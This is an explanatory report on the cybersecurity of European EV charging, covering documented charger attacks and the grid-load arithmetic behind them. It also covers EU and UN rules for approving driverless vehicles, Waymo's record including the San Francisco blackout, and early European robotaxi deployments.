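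The German results show that old hardware is not the main obstacle to TLS. EnBW and Aral both buy most of their fast chargers from the manufacturer Alpitronic, but of the Alpitronic chargers tested, only Aral's offered TLS. The operator has to obtain and install certificates, and operators have mostly done so only when they wanted to sell Plug and Charge.

Löw and colleagues consider certificate fees a barrier, but Szakály and colleagues thought any charging company could afford the price they found, which was €3,900 per company plus €0.99 per charger per year. In the first year, a network with 1,000 chargers would pay €4,890, or less than €5 per charger, while a hotel with ten would pay €391 per charger. The fee may therefore deter the smallest operators, but it hardly explains why networks with thousands of chargers don't use certificates. The work of installing and renewing certificates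 on equipment from several manufacturers is a more likely reason.

A charger can be impersonated even if it uses TLS. A browser rejects a certificate issued to a different site from the one requested, but a car has no particular charger to check for, so it accepts any valid charger certificate from an authority it trusts. A thief who extracted the certificate from one charger could use it to impersonate others in different cities or countries. Szakály and colleagues suggested adding the charger's location to the certificate, which a car with satellite navigation could compare with its own position.

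### Interrupted charging

The easiest attack, interrupting a charge, is also the least dangerous. If a car and a fast charger stop communicating, the standard requires them to stop the power at once. This is sensible because the cable may be carrying hundreds of amperes, but it lets anyone who can disrupt the communication end the charge. In *Brokenwire*, Köhler, Baker and colleagues (2022) did this by radio with seven vehicles and 18 chargers. Their signal worked from up to 47 metres away with less than one watt, and it passed through fences and between floors.

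If jamming interrupts charging, a single driver can restart the session or go elsewhere, but a depot full of electric buses or ambulances has fewer alternatives, particularly if the attack lasts all night. Home charging that uses only the electrical handshake is not affected. Encryption does not prevent the jamming, though better modem software might. None of the 325 chargers in the survey, which ended two years after the disclosure, had modem software recent enough to include a fix.

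An attack on a management system can reach many chargers. *Power Jacking Your Station* (Nasr, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) examined 16 such systems: five built into chargers, three phone apps and eight websites. It found 13 classes of severe weakness, most of them familiar from ordinary websites, such as missing password checks and forms that let an attacker send commands to the database. An attacker could use one flaw to make a Schneider Electric charger restart every 30 seconds, which made it useless. Schneider Electric acknowledged the findings and registered 12 vulnerabilities.

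The researchers chose systems that they could find online, so their sample cannot show what share of all chargers has such flaws. But other tests suggest that the problem is common. Communications of the ACM reported that security engineers in Britain could repeatedly switch some European home chargers on and off in unison. Another team later found six previously unknown flaws across 16 live OCPP back ends, according to CyberInsider.

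Attackers have interrupted charging at public stations, not just in tests. In February 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, chargers on the motorway between Moscow and St Petersburg stopped working and displayed slogans against the Russian president. The Russian grid company Rosseti blamed a Ukrainian supplier that had kept remote access to the equipment. A few weeks later, council-owned chargers on the Isle of Wight in England displayed a pornographic website.

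Lists of such incidents need careful reading because they may count the discovery of a flaw as an attack. IOActive's *World-Wide Electric Vehicle (EV) Charging Infrastructure Trends* starts its list of early cyberattacks with 13 vulnerabilities that researchers discovered in one manufacturer's charging software in July 2021. The entry does not show that a criminal used any of them.

### Billing fraud

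A driver with a copied charging card can charge at another driver's expense, while an attacker with access to a management system could commit fraud on a larger scale. Nasr and colleagues found database flaws that exposed billing and refund records, so an attacker could have reduced a bill or claimed money back. The Chaos Computer Club warned that a dishonest operator could also simulate charging sessions with stolen card numbers to increase its revenue.

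NewMotion's statement in 2017 that it knew of no misuse is weak evidence that none occurred. A charger that accepts a copied card cannot tell it from the original, so the company would depend on customers to notice misuse. Criminals in several European countries have since put stickers with false QR codes on charging stations, which requires no access to the charger's software. Drivers who scan the codes enter their card details on a fake payment page. Plug and Charge would protect these drivers because they would have no reason to scan a code.

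### Battery damage

National experts rated battery overcharging among the most serious risks to connected cars, but the experimental evidence for it is recent and limited. In January 2026, Szakály, Martinovic and colleagues reported in *DCeption* the first wireless man-in-the-middle attack on the messages that control fast charging. In such an attack, an outsider relays the messages between car and charger and can change them. The laboratory equipment worked reliably at 1.5 metres from the cable.

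An attacker can prevent a car and a charger from using TLS encryption by making each treat the other as an older device that lacks it. This works because the car and charger decide whether to use TLS before encryption begins, and neither can check who sent those first messages. Researchers demonstrated the attack on a commercial charger that supported Plug and Charge and a device imitating a car. Both would otherwise have used encryption, but they accepted a session without it.

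The team then altered the power messages for two real cars. One car displayed a charging power of more than 900 kilowatts while it was receiving about 40. Both cars evidently relied on their own sensors for safety, which is good, but neither stopped charging when the reported voltage became impossible for its battery.

In the most serious test, a car with a nearly full battery was requesting 64 amperes. The attacker changed the request, and the charger raised the current to 124 amperes. The car sent messages to reduce the current and then to stop charging, but the attacker hid both from the charger. After 17 seconds the charger shut down, probably because the car had disconnected its battery or used the electrical handshake to signal a fault.

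At roughly 400 volts, the additional 60 amperes amount to 24 kilowatts, which over 17 seconds adds only 0.11 kilowatt-hours, or about 0.2 per cent of the capacity of a 50-kilowatt-hour battery. The car could also accept 165 amperes when its battery was emptier. The test showed that an outsider can briefly override a car's request, but not that this would damage a battery or start a fire. A 400-kilowatt charger could deliver far more energy in the same time, but the researchers did not try this on one. Suddenly disconnecting at such a high current could also damage the car's switches.

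There appears to be no public record of an overcharging attack outside a test. The researchers recommended that chargers raise the current only gradually, which would give the car time to disconnect. This would also help guard against programming errors.

### How many chargers it would take to disturb the grid

Electricity supply and demand must match from one second to the next. If demand suddenly exceeds supply, generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls below its normal 50 hertz. A sudden surplus of supply raises it. Continental Europe's grid operators keep reserves for a sudden imbalance of 3,000 megawatts in either direction, about the output of two large nuclear reactors. The reserves must be fully active within 30 seconds.

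An attacker could in principle cause an imbalance of that size by switching many chargers on or off together:

- With 11-kilowatt home chargers: 3,000,000 kW ÷ 11 kW = about 273,000 chargers.
- With 150-kilowatt fast chargers: 3,000,000 kW ÷ 150 kW = 20,000 chargers.

These numbers assume that every charger the attacker controls is usable at that moment. To switch off load, the attacker needs cars that are already charging at full power. To add load, the attacker needs cars that are plugged in, idle and not yet full. Most chargers are neither at any given time, so the attacker would have to control many more:

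| Share of controlled chargers usable at the moment of attack | Home chargers needed (11 kW) | Fast chargers needed (150 kW) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 273,000 | 20,000 |
| One in two | 545,000 | 40,000 |
| One in ten | 2.7 million | 200,000 |

Europe had about 147,000 fast chargers in September 2024, according to figures used by Szakály and colleagues. If one in ten were usable, even an attacker who controlled all of them would have fallen short. The number of chargers and their power are both growing quickly, though. On the other hand, many cars draw less than the charger's rated power, and fast charging slows as the battery fills.

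The number of companies an attacker must break into may matter more than the number of chargers. Alpitronic made nearly two-thirds, or about 27,000, of the German fast-charging points studied by Löw and colleagues. At 150 kilowatts each, they could draw 4,050 megawatts if all were in use and 405 megawatts if one in ten were. EnBW, the largest operator, has 7,593 points, which could draw 1,140 megawatts if all were in use. Nobody has shown that an attacker could control all the chargers in either group. But a bad software update could affect a large share of a manufacturer's chargers without anyone having to attack each one.

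The calculation also leaves out the state of the grid. An imbalance of more than 3,000 megawatts would exceed what the reserves are meant to cover, but it would not necessarily cause a blackout. If the frequency fell to about 49 hertz, automatic systems would begin to disconnect some customers to save the rest of the grid. But a smaller attack could be enough if a large power station had just failed.

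Local networks can fail much sooner. A neighbourhood transformer rated at 630 kilovolt-amperes reaches its limit when 57 wallboxes charge at 11 kilowatts each, even with no other demand on the street. The likely result is a blown fuse and a local power cut that would not spread across the continent.

### What the simulations add

Nasr and colleagues simulated attacks on a standard test grid with nine connection points, three generators and a total demand of 315 megawatts. In the first attack, about 3,000 cars started charging at the same time at 7.2 kilowatts each. This added 21.6 megawatts, or 6.9 per cent of demand, and lowered the frequency from its normal 60 hertz to below 59.5, a level the researchers treated as critical.

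Continental Europe is a thousand times larger. On a day when it uses 300,000 megawatts, 6.9 per cent would be about 20,600 megawatts. For a proportionally equal disturbance, an attacker would need 1.9 million home chargers or 137,000 fast chargers, all usable at once, which is almost seven times the result of the simple sum.

The percentages do not apply exactly to a real grid. The heavy rotating generators of a large grid resist changes in frequency, and a nine-point model cannot represent this well. The researchers also treated a fall of 0.5 hertz as critical, whereas the continental European grid is designed to allow a brief fall of up to 0.8 hertz. The simulation is more useful for showing how an attack would unfold than for estimating how many chargers an attacker would need.

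In the second simulated attack, 15,000 cars fed 51.7 megawatts back into the grid and pushed the frequency above 61.5 hertz. This requires chargers that work in both directions, which are still rare, and Nasr and colleagues accepted that the attack might not yet be feasible. The third attack alternated between the first two. The attacker reversed each change once the grid's generators had adjusted to it, so the frequency swung between too low and too high for as long as the attack lasted. The simple sum leaves out this effect because it treats the attack as a single step.

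No charger attack outside a simulation appears to have disturbed a power grid.

A random delay is an inexpensive way to protect the grid from sudden swings in demand. Since 2022, the United Kingdom has required new home chargers to delay changes in load by a random period of up to ten minutes by default. If 3,000 megawatts of load were added evenly over ten minutes, the grid would have to absorb 5 megawatts a second, well within what its reserves can handle. The delay has to be in the charger, because an attacker who controlled the back end could remove a delay that existed only there. An attacker who could replace the charger's software could remove the delay there too.

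Encryption would not stop someone who had taken over the back end, because the chargers would receive properly encrypted commands from the right sender. Operators can instead watch for unusual behaviour, and researchers have published many detection systems with accuracies above 95 per cent. These figures deserve little weight so far because, as Bean and Manias point out, the most widely used dataset comes from test set-ups with a single charger each.

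Chen, Jacob and Zhang (2026) note in *Benchmarking Cyberattack Detection in Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure with User Updates* that real attacks to learn from are also scarce. They used 1,213 real charging sessions but had to simulate the attacks. In 45 of the sessions, the driver changed the amount of energy or the departure time after plugging in. One halved the energy request from 68 to 34 kilowatt-hours. A detector that treated every such change as an attack would annoy ordinary drivers.

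### The European rules

Four sets of EU rules now cover parts of this system:

| Rules | Who must comply | Main duties | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive | Medium-sized and large charge point operators | Manage cyber risks, report serious incidents | National laws due by 17 October 2024 |
| Network code on cybersecurity | Electricity companies with a high or critical impact, which can include charge point operators | Regular risk assessments, common security controls | In force since June 2024, with duties phased in |
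| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of chargers | Secure design, security updates, reports of exploited flaws | Reporting since 11 September 2026, other duties from 11 December 2027 |
| Standards under the Alternative Fuels Infrastructure Regulation | New and renovated public chargers | Support for ISO 15118 | Since 8 January 2026, with a further step on 1 January 2027 |

Under NIS2, an operator must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. The directive generally applies to companies with at least 50 employees, or with a turnover and balance sheet above €10 million. Many member states missed the deadline for putting the directive into national law. Germany's law took effect in December 2025, more than a year late.

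The size limit leaves out many small operators, although their chargers may use the same back-end software as those of large ones. A household that owns a home wallbox is not a charge point operator, and a manufacturer whose servers can control hundreds of thousands of wallboxes may not count as one either. The manufacturer may still have duties under NIS2, which also covers makers of electrical equipment, but those duties were not written for remotely controlled fleets.

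The network code deals with the risk to the grid more directly. It places stricter duties on companies if the damage a cyberattack on them could do to electricity flows between countries exceeds certain thresholds. This is sensible for a very large charging network, but it works less well for risks that many medium-sized operators share through a common supplier, unless the authorities also classify that supplier as critical.

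The Cyber Resilience Act fills part of this gap because it applies to the product. It will require manufacturers to sell chargers without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings, and to provide security updates, normally for at least five years. It also covers remote servers that a product needs to work, if the manufacturer is responsible for them. Since September 2026 manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, including in products already sold. Chargers with a Wi-Fi or mobile connection have also had to meet basic cybersecurity requirements under EU radio equipment law since August 2025.

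The largest gap in the act is its exemption for old chargers. A charger placed on the market before 11 December 2027 does not have to meet the design and update requirements unless someone substantially modifies it. One sold in 2027 and used for ten years could still be running in 2037 without meeting them. The chargers in the surveys, which had the weakest protection, will therefore mostly remain outside the act for their whole working lives. The exemption is understandable, since recalling every older charger would be very expensive and leave drivers with fewer places to charge.

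The communication standards have a similar limit. Public chargers installed or renovated since 8 January 2026 must support ISO 15118-2, which makes TLS encryption optional. From 1 January 2027 they must also support ISO 15118-20, which makes it compulsory. This improves security when a new car and a new charger both require encryption, but it does not remove the weakness that the man-in-the-middle attack exploited, because a new charger may still accept an unencrypted session from a car that appears to be old.

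Switching off the older versions would solve the problem, but many existing cars could no longer use the chargers. Szakály, Martinovic and colleagues think the change could take a decade. In the meantime, they propose sending the encryption key through the electrical handshake, which does not leak by radio as the digital messages do. The charger would vary its 5 per cent pulse between 4 and 6 per cent to represent the digits of the key. Older cars would work as before, because the standard already allows such variation, and newer ones would receive the key in less than a fifth of a second. Some existing cars and chargers might need only a software update, but the standards do not yet include the method.

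## From 2018: approving vehicles that drive themselves

In its 2018 strategy, the Commission expected that cars and lorries able to do some motorway driving by themselves would be on sale by 2020, and that full autonomy would be standard by 2030. EU type-approval law had no procedure for driverless vehicles at the time, because it was written for vehicles with someone in the front seat to steer, brake and respond to warnings.

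The EU created a legal basis for approving automated vehicles in November 2019 with the General Safety Regulation. It requires these vehicles to have a driving data recorder, as well as systems that take over control from the driver and monitor the vehicle and its surroundings. The Commission was to write the technical details later.

Rules for Level 3 came first. UN Regulation 157 has allowed automated lane keeping since 2021, at first up to 60 km/h and now up to 130 km/h. The system stops the car if the driver does not respond to a request to take over. A Level 4 vehicle may have no driver to take over, so its approval has to cover much more.

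### The Jeep takeover and UN Regulations 155 and 156

In July 2015 two American security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, took control of a Jeep Cherokee from several miles away while a journalist was driving it on a motorway near St Louis. They reached the car's entertainment system over the mobile network. That system was supposed to be separate from the internal network that carries commands to the engine, brakes and steering, but the researchers found a way to get from one to the other. They disabled the accelerator on the motorway and later the brakes in a car park. They could turn the steering wheel only when the car was reversing at low speed.

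Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles within days. It could not update the vehicles remotely, so it posted USB sticks to the owners, who had to install the update themselves or visit a dealer. Meanwhile, the mobile operator blocked the researchers' route through its network.

The Jeep had a weak barrier between its outside connection and its controls, and its manufacturer had no quick way to repair it. In June 2020, the UN vehicle forum adopted UN Regulations 155 and 156, which deal with these two problems. Other cases also influenced the rules, but the Jeep was the best-known demonstration that a remote attack could affect how a car drives.

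Under Regulation 155, a manufacturer first obtains a certificate, valid for up to three years, for how it manages cybersecurity across the company and its suppliers. For each vehicle type, it then has to assess the risks, show how it has reduced them and test the result. After approval, it must watch for attacks and report to the authority at least once a year. The regulation mainly concerns attacks by outsiders and does much less about manufacturers or suppliers that misuse their own access.

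Regulation 156 requires the manufacturer to decide, before it sends an update, whether the update affects anything that the authority approved. Changing the colours on the navigation screen would not, but changing automatic emergency braking probably would, and the manufacturer would then need to get the approval extended first. The weakness of this rule is that it relies on the manufacturer to make the first judgement about which updates matter. An identification number links the approved functions to the software version, so that inspectors can check what a car is running.

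In the EU, both regulations have applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan in the EU in 2024 because its electronics did not meet the cybersecurity rules. Cars already on the road do not have to comply. Since the average car in the EU is about 12 years old, many cars with designs not approved under these regulations will still be in use in the late 2030s.

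### What a Level 4 system must show

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out the detailed rules for driverless vehicles. The rules originally covered only vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, vehicles that travel a fixed route between two hubs, and cars that park themselves in a car park. They did not cover private cars that could drive their owners anywhere.

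The approval works roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer defines the conditions in which the system can drive, such as the area, the road types, the weather and the time of day.
2. It submits a safety concept, which argues from evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk in those conditions. Engineers call such an argument a safety case.
3. The authority or its technical service examines the argument and audits the manufacturer's safety management.
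4. It carries out or witnesses tests on a track and on public roads. Simulation can add to these tests but not replace them.
5. After approval, the manufacturer monitors the vehicles and reports on their safety.

A risk is "unreasonable" if it is higher than that of a human-driven vehicle doing a comparable job. In a footnote, the Commission suggests a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, based on EU crash data for cars, lorries, buses and coaches. Manufacturers may choose another measure if they can justify it.

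The tests use traffic scenarios that cover ordinary situations, critical situations and failures. A vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h with a clear view must avoid a pedestrian who steps out at 5 km/h or a cyclist who crosses at 15 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must slow by at least 20 km/h before the impact.

For a vehicle that cuts in ahead, the rules set a minimum time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. The automated vehicle must avoid a crash if the time to collision is greater than

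*v* / (2*β*) + *ρ* + *τ*/2

where *v* is the closing speed, *β* the maximum braking, *ρ* the reaction time (0.1 seconds) and *τ* the time the brakes need to reach full force. For a car with belted passengers, *β* is 6 m/s² and *τ* is 0.3 seconds. A shuttle with standing passengers has to brake more gently, at 2.4 m/s², because hard braking could throw them to the floor.

| Closing speed | Belted passengers: time | Gap | Standing passengers: time | Gap |
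|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0.94 s | 8 m | 1.90 s | 16 m |
| 50 km/h | 1.41 s | 20 m | 3.05 s | 42 m |
| 60 km/h | 1.64 s | 27 m | 3.63 s | 61 m |

If a slower car pulls in 30 metres ahead and the gap is closing at 50 km/h, a robotaxi with belted passengers must avoid the crash, but the rules do not require this of a shuttle with standing passengers.

When the system fails or reaches the limits of its permitted conditions, it must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. The vehicle switches on its hazard lights and stops in the safest possible place, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². At that rate, stopping from 50 km/h takes about 3.5 seconds and 24 metres. The vehicle may set off again only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause has gone.

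The operator can be a person in a control centre, whom the regulation calls a remote intervention operator. This person may start or stop the system, change the route, or confirm a manoeuvre that the stationary vehicle has proposed, but may not drive. The automated driving system must still do all the steering and braking. The vehicle therefore depends less on a fast mobile connection, since a delay of a few seconds may hold up traffic but does not affect braking.

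Manufacturers must report a crash "without delay" if someone needs medical help, an airbag opens or the damage exceeds a threshold. They have a month to report certain other events, such as the vehicle driving outside its permitted conditions or failing to reach a safe stop. They only have to include communication failures and cybersecurity events that cause none of these outcomes in the annual report, which is surprisingly slow for problems that could affect a whole fleet at once.

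### The limit of 1,500 vehicles

Driverless vehicles have so far used a small-series procedure that exempts them from some ordinary vehicle rules. In return, the EU limits each type to 1,500 registrations a year. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, had about 2,500 cars in late 2025. A single-type fleet of that size could not be fully registered in the EU until the second year.

In 2022, the Commission planned to write the requirements for approving vehicles in unlimited series by July 2024. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) first lifted the limit on series size, but only for automated valet parking. The change took effect on 24 March 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

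Automated parking was the easiest place to start because the cars move at 30 km/h at most, and many have ordinary steering and brakes that existing UN rules already cover. The Commission allowed approval for unlimited numbers of these cars but added stricter tests in return. The car must avoid every collision with people or obstacles in its path, including objects placed behind a bend or at the foot of a ramp. A separate EU act brings these vehicles into the ordinary approval procedure for whole vehicles.

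Robotaxis, shuttles and driverless lorries are still subject to the limit. Commission officials said in December 2025 that they intended to finish the Level 4 rules by 2027, according to Connected Automated Driving's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025).

### The UN regulation of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN vehicle forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported. The forum adopted two texts because countries approve vehicles in different ways. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that use type-approval, including EU members. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules. The other text, a global technical regulation, also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers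 certify their own vehicles.

Both follow much the same approach as the EU rules of 2022. The manufacturer needs a safety management system and a safety case, and must test the driving system virtually, on a track and on real roads, then monitor it after sale. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists these duties for the global text. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, points out that the draft did not set a single performance threshold.

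The lack of a threshold makes sense, because a shuttle on a campus and a lorry on a motorway face different dangers, but it leaves much to each approval authority's judgement. A manufacturer can choose which country to apply in, and a lenient authority's approval would also count in the others. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the FIA, the international motoring federation, called the rules the beginning of an evolving framework rather than a "definitive validation" of the technology.

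Older vehicle rules also need changes, because many were written for a driver who looks in a mirror or presses a pedal. By June 2026, expert groups had submitted 92 proposals to amend 88 UN regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Under the forum's rules, each country sets its own traffic law, so an approved vehicle may still need permission to drive without anyone at the wheel.

### The power cut in San Francisco

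On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Many of Waymo's driverless cars stopped at junctions or in the road with their hazard lights on, and some blocked other traffic. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, asked the company to take its cars off the streets. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

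Waymo explained three days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a junction where every driver has to stop and take turns, as Californian law requires. They passed more than 7,000 dark lights that Saturday. But a car sometimes sends a remote employee a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The power cut produced so many requests at once that the employees fell behind, and the cars waited in the road for an answer.

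A fairly small overload can cause long waits. Suppose ten employees each need 30 seconds per request, so together they answer 20 a minute. If 25 requests arrive every minute, the queue grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait seven and a half minutes. Meanwhile, the stationary cars may block others and cause more requests.

Waymo said it would improve its emergency procedures and give its cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights are out more decisively. With this information, the cars would send fewer requests for a human check, which is safer only if they judge these junctions well themselves.

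California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars, and its Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the taxi services, said they were looking into the incident. The motor vehicle department was already revising its rules. The version it completed in 2026 requires companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds and lets officials order driverless cars out of an area.

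The EU rules would allow the same design because they let a remote operator confirm a manoeuvre while the vehicle is stationary. They require authorities to test what happens when the operator is absent or the connection fails, and to check that the vehicle does not keep blocking the lane with unnecessary stops. But an authority normally tests one vehicle at a time, so a car that waits for an operator could pass even though several hundred waiting at once would bring a district's traffic to a standstill. The approval should also cover the control centre's capacity in a citywide emergency.

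### How far safety may depend on outside signals

The San Francisco cars read the traffic lights with cameras, so they did not need a radio message from them. They still depended on working lights and on operators who answered quickly. The power cut disabled the lights, which overloaded the operators.

During the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, traffic lights stopped working in both countries and much of the mobile network failed within hours. A driverless car would have had to decide by itself what to do at each junction. The rules for junctions where the lights are out also vary by country. In Germany, drivers follow the priority signs, and where there are none they give way to traffic from the right. Software that always applied California's rule would be wrong there.

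The EU rules allow a manufacturer to rely on outside equipment, such as roadside sensors, position markers or remote servers, but it has to list that equipment and analyse what happens if it fails. For valet parking, the Commission also requires that the "availability, compatibility and security" of outside information be ensured while the car is driving itself. The manufacturer remains solely responsible for meeting the requirements, whoever operates the equipment.

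This can work in a car park, where one company can maintain all the sensors and close the entrance if they fail. It would be much harder in a city, where the manufacturer has no control over the traffic lights and may not know that one is faulty. The car's type-approval also does not cover the roadside units that send messages to the car.

In a city, signals from outside the car should therefore only supplement its own sensors. If a message and the camera indicate different colours for a traffic light, the car should act on the more cautious one. A false message could still make the car stop unnecessarily, but not drive through a red light.

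Stopping protects the passengers of a car with a failed sensor, but a stationary car can block an ambulance or cause a rear-end crash. The EU rules therefore require the car to stop in the "safest possible place", though a car surrounded by traffic may have no good place to stop.

### Whether driverless cars crash less

Most of the evidence comes from Waymo. The company reported that its cars had driven 127 million miles (204 million kilometres) without a human driver by September 2025. They had around 80 per cent fewer crashes causing any injury than human drivers in the same cities, and around 90 per cent fewer causing serious injury or death.

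In a peer-reviewed study of Waymo's first 56.7 million miles, Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for the company, compared its crashes in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with police records of crashes involving human drivers in those areas. They left out motorways and adjusted for Waymo driving more in some districts than others. Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists. The largest difference was in injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, with 96 per cent fewer.

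Companies must report far smaller crashes than most drivers report, so the researchers also corrected for human crashes that never reach the police, which they assumed were 32 per cent of injury crashes. Most of the difference remains without this correction. For example, if the corrected human rate is 100 and the driverless rate is 20, the driverless rate is 80 per cent lower. Without the correction, the human rate would be 68, and the driverless rate would still be 71 per cent lower.

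Insurance claims provide a check that does not rely on police records. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, compared claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo had two injury claims, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers, and nine property damage claims, compared with about 78. The difference was almost as large when the comparison included only people driving recent car models, so newer safety equipment is not the main explanation.

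The evidence for fewer injuries on these streets is strong, even though Waymo helped to produce all of it. The figures reveal little about deaths, which are much rarer. American drivers are involved in roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to be involved in only one or two over Waymo's 127 million miles.

The EU's suggested target of one death per 10 million hours is similarly hard to verify. At an average of 25 km/h, Waymo's 204 million kilometres took about 8 million hours. If the true rate were on target, the chance of no deaths in *T* hours would be *e* to the power of −*T*/10,000,000. This falls to 5 per cent at 30 million hours, so a fleet would have to drive that long without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it met the target. A city with 100 vehicles, each driving 16 hours a day, would need 51 years. Authorities will have to rely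 on injuries, near misses and scenario tests instead.

A low average crash rate can also hide a specific fault. Waymo's overall crash rate was low, but the company recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, which is illegal and dangerous to children.

The results may not carry over fully to Europe. Waymo built its record mainly in cities with wide streets and little snow, while many European cities have narrow streets, trams and far more cyclists. European roads are also already safer. The EU has about 45 road deaths a year per million inhabitants and the United States about 115, partly because Americans drive more. A system that is much safer than the average driver in Phoenix could therefore have a smaller advantage in Stockholm. The figures apply only to Waymo, so another company's system would need its own evidence.

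### What the AI Act adds

Most duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 concern AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The act largely leaves vehicles, including their driving software, to type-approval law, but the Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components. Manufacturers thus avoid two separate approvals for the same software. However, the requirements will apply to manufacturers only once the Commission has put them into vehicle rules, and the act sets no date for this.

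The act applies directly to AI in road traffic management. It counts a system as high-risk if it is meant to be a safety component in managing and operating road traffic. The provider must then manage the system's risks, use suitable data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and protect the system against attack.

It is not always clear which traffic systems count as high-risk. Software that detects a slow pedestrian and holds the red light for cars probably does, but software that only adjusts green times to shorten queues may not, particularly if separate hardware prevents conflicting green lights. A city that buys one product for both purposes would be wise to treat it as high-risk.

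These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Parliament and the Council agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use before the new date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Much of the AI at Europe's junctions may therefore not be subject to the high-risk duties for several more years.

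### Where driverless vehicles operate in Europe

EU approval covers the vehicle, while each member state decides whether and where it may operate. Germany passed a law in 2021 that allows Level 4 vehicles in areas approved by the regional authorities, provided a technical supervisor oversees them, possibly from a control centre. France has allowed driverless passenger services on predefined routes or in predefined zones since September 2022. A robotaxi that served the German border town in the earlier example would need Dutch permission to make the commuter's trip into the Netherlands.

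Services have started to grow. In Zagreb, the Croatian company Verne began selling robotaxi rides in April 2026, in cars that use technology from the Chinese company Pony.ai. Volkswagen's subsidiary MOIA has been testing automated electric vans in Hamburg. Euronews' *From Madrid to Zagreb, Europe's autonomous vehicles are multiplying* (2026) also reported that driverless lorries were running between warehouses of the supermarket chain Lidl, and said regulators were moving faster than expected.

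On 8 June 2026, 18 member states signed a declaration on large-scale cross-border testbeds for autonomous vehicles, according to the European Commission's *EU Ministers back cross-border initiative for autonomous vehicle testbeds* (2026). The signatories included Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands. The Brussels Times' *EU ramps up autonomous vehicle trials with new multi-country partnership* (2026) reported that Spain, Portugal, Slovakia and Norway had joined by 29 September, bringing the total to 22 countries.

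The signatories want common criteria for access to the testbeds and will "strive for mutual recognition" of one another's approvals, according to the Council of the EU's *EU Large-Scale Cross-Border Testbed initiative for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The declaration does not oblige them to accept any vehicle. As a first step, the EU has set aside €20 million for digital infrastructure, less than €1 million per participating country.

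The Commission launched a scheme for cities in the same month, described in its *Autonomous Drive Ambition Cities (ADACities) Initiative* (2026). Participants are to aim for fleets of at least 100 automated vehicles by 2030, with European manufacturers and technology at the centre. The Commission had received 39 expressions of interest from city-led partnerships, according to its *European cities set out ambitions for autonomous mobility under ADACities*, published on 4 December.

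If all 39 partnerships reached 100 vehicles, they would have 3,900 in total. Even if they all chose the same vehicle type, the limit of 1,500 registrations a year per type would allow this within three years. The limit is therefore unlikely to stop these cities from reaching that total by 2030, though it may discourage a manufacturer from building a production line. The applicants instead cited differing national approval procedures and the difficulty of paying for a service once the test funding ends.

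By 1 December 2026, Estonia, Austria, Latvia, the Netherlands, Portugal, Slovakia and Spain had asked the Commission for harmonised rules on autonomous vehicles, according to *Shtatë vende të BE-së kërkojnë rregulla të përbashkëta për automjetet autonome* (2026), a report by the Albanian news site 24 Orë. All except Latvia had already signed the testbed declaration, so those six evidently did not think voluntary cooperation was enough. Common vehicle rules alone would not solve their problem, because the EU also has 27 different sets of traffic rules. Pierfrancesco Maran, an Italian member of the European Parliament, has blamed these for a "stalemate" and proposed a European mobility agency to help harmonise them.

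### Finland and Tesla's supervised system

The most widely debated approval of 2026 concerns Tesla Assisted Driving, formerly called Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The system steers, accelerates and brakes, but it does not make the car driverless. The driver must watch the road and remains responsible, so this is a Level 2 system.

Parts of the system go beyond the UN rule for driver assistance, so the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved it in April under an exemption for new technology. The approval is provisional and at first applies only in the Netherlands. Other member states may recognise it while the EU considers whether to authorise the system in all of them.

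Finland recognised the Dutch approval on 10 November and announced it the next day, according to EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026). BriefTea's *Tesla driver-assist system now legal in Finland* reported that Tesla had changed the system's name and made its speed settings stricter. Estimates of the number of compatible cars in Finland range from 6,500 to 9,000. Finnish winters will be a hard test because snow and slush can cover the cameras the system depends on.

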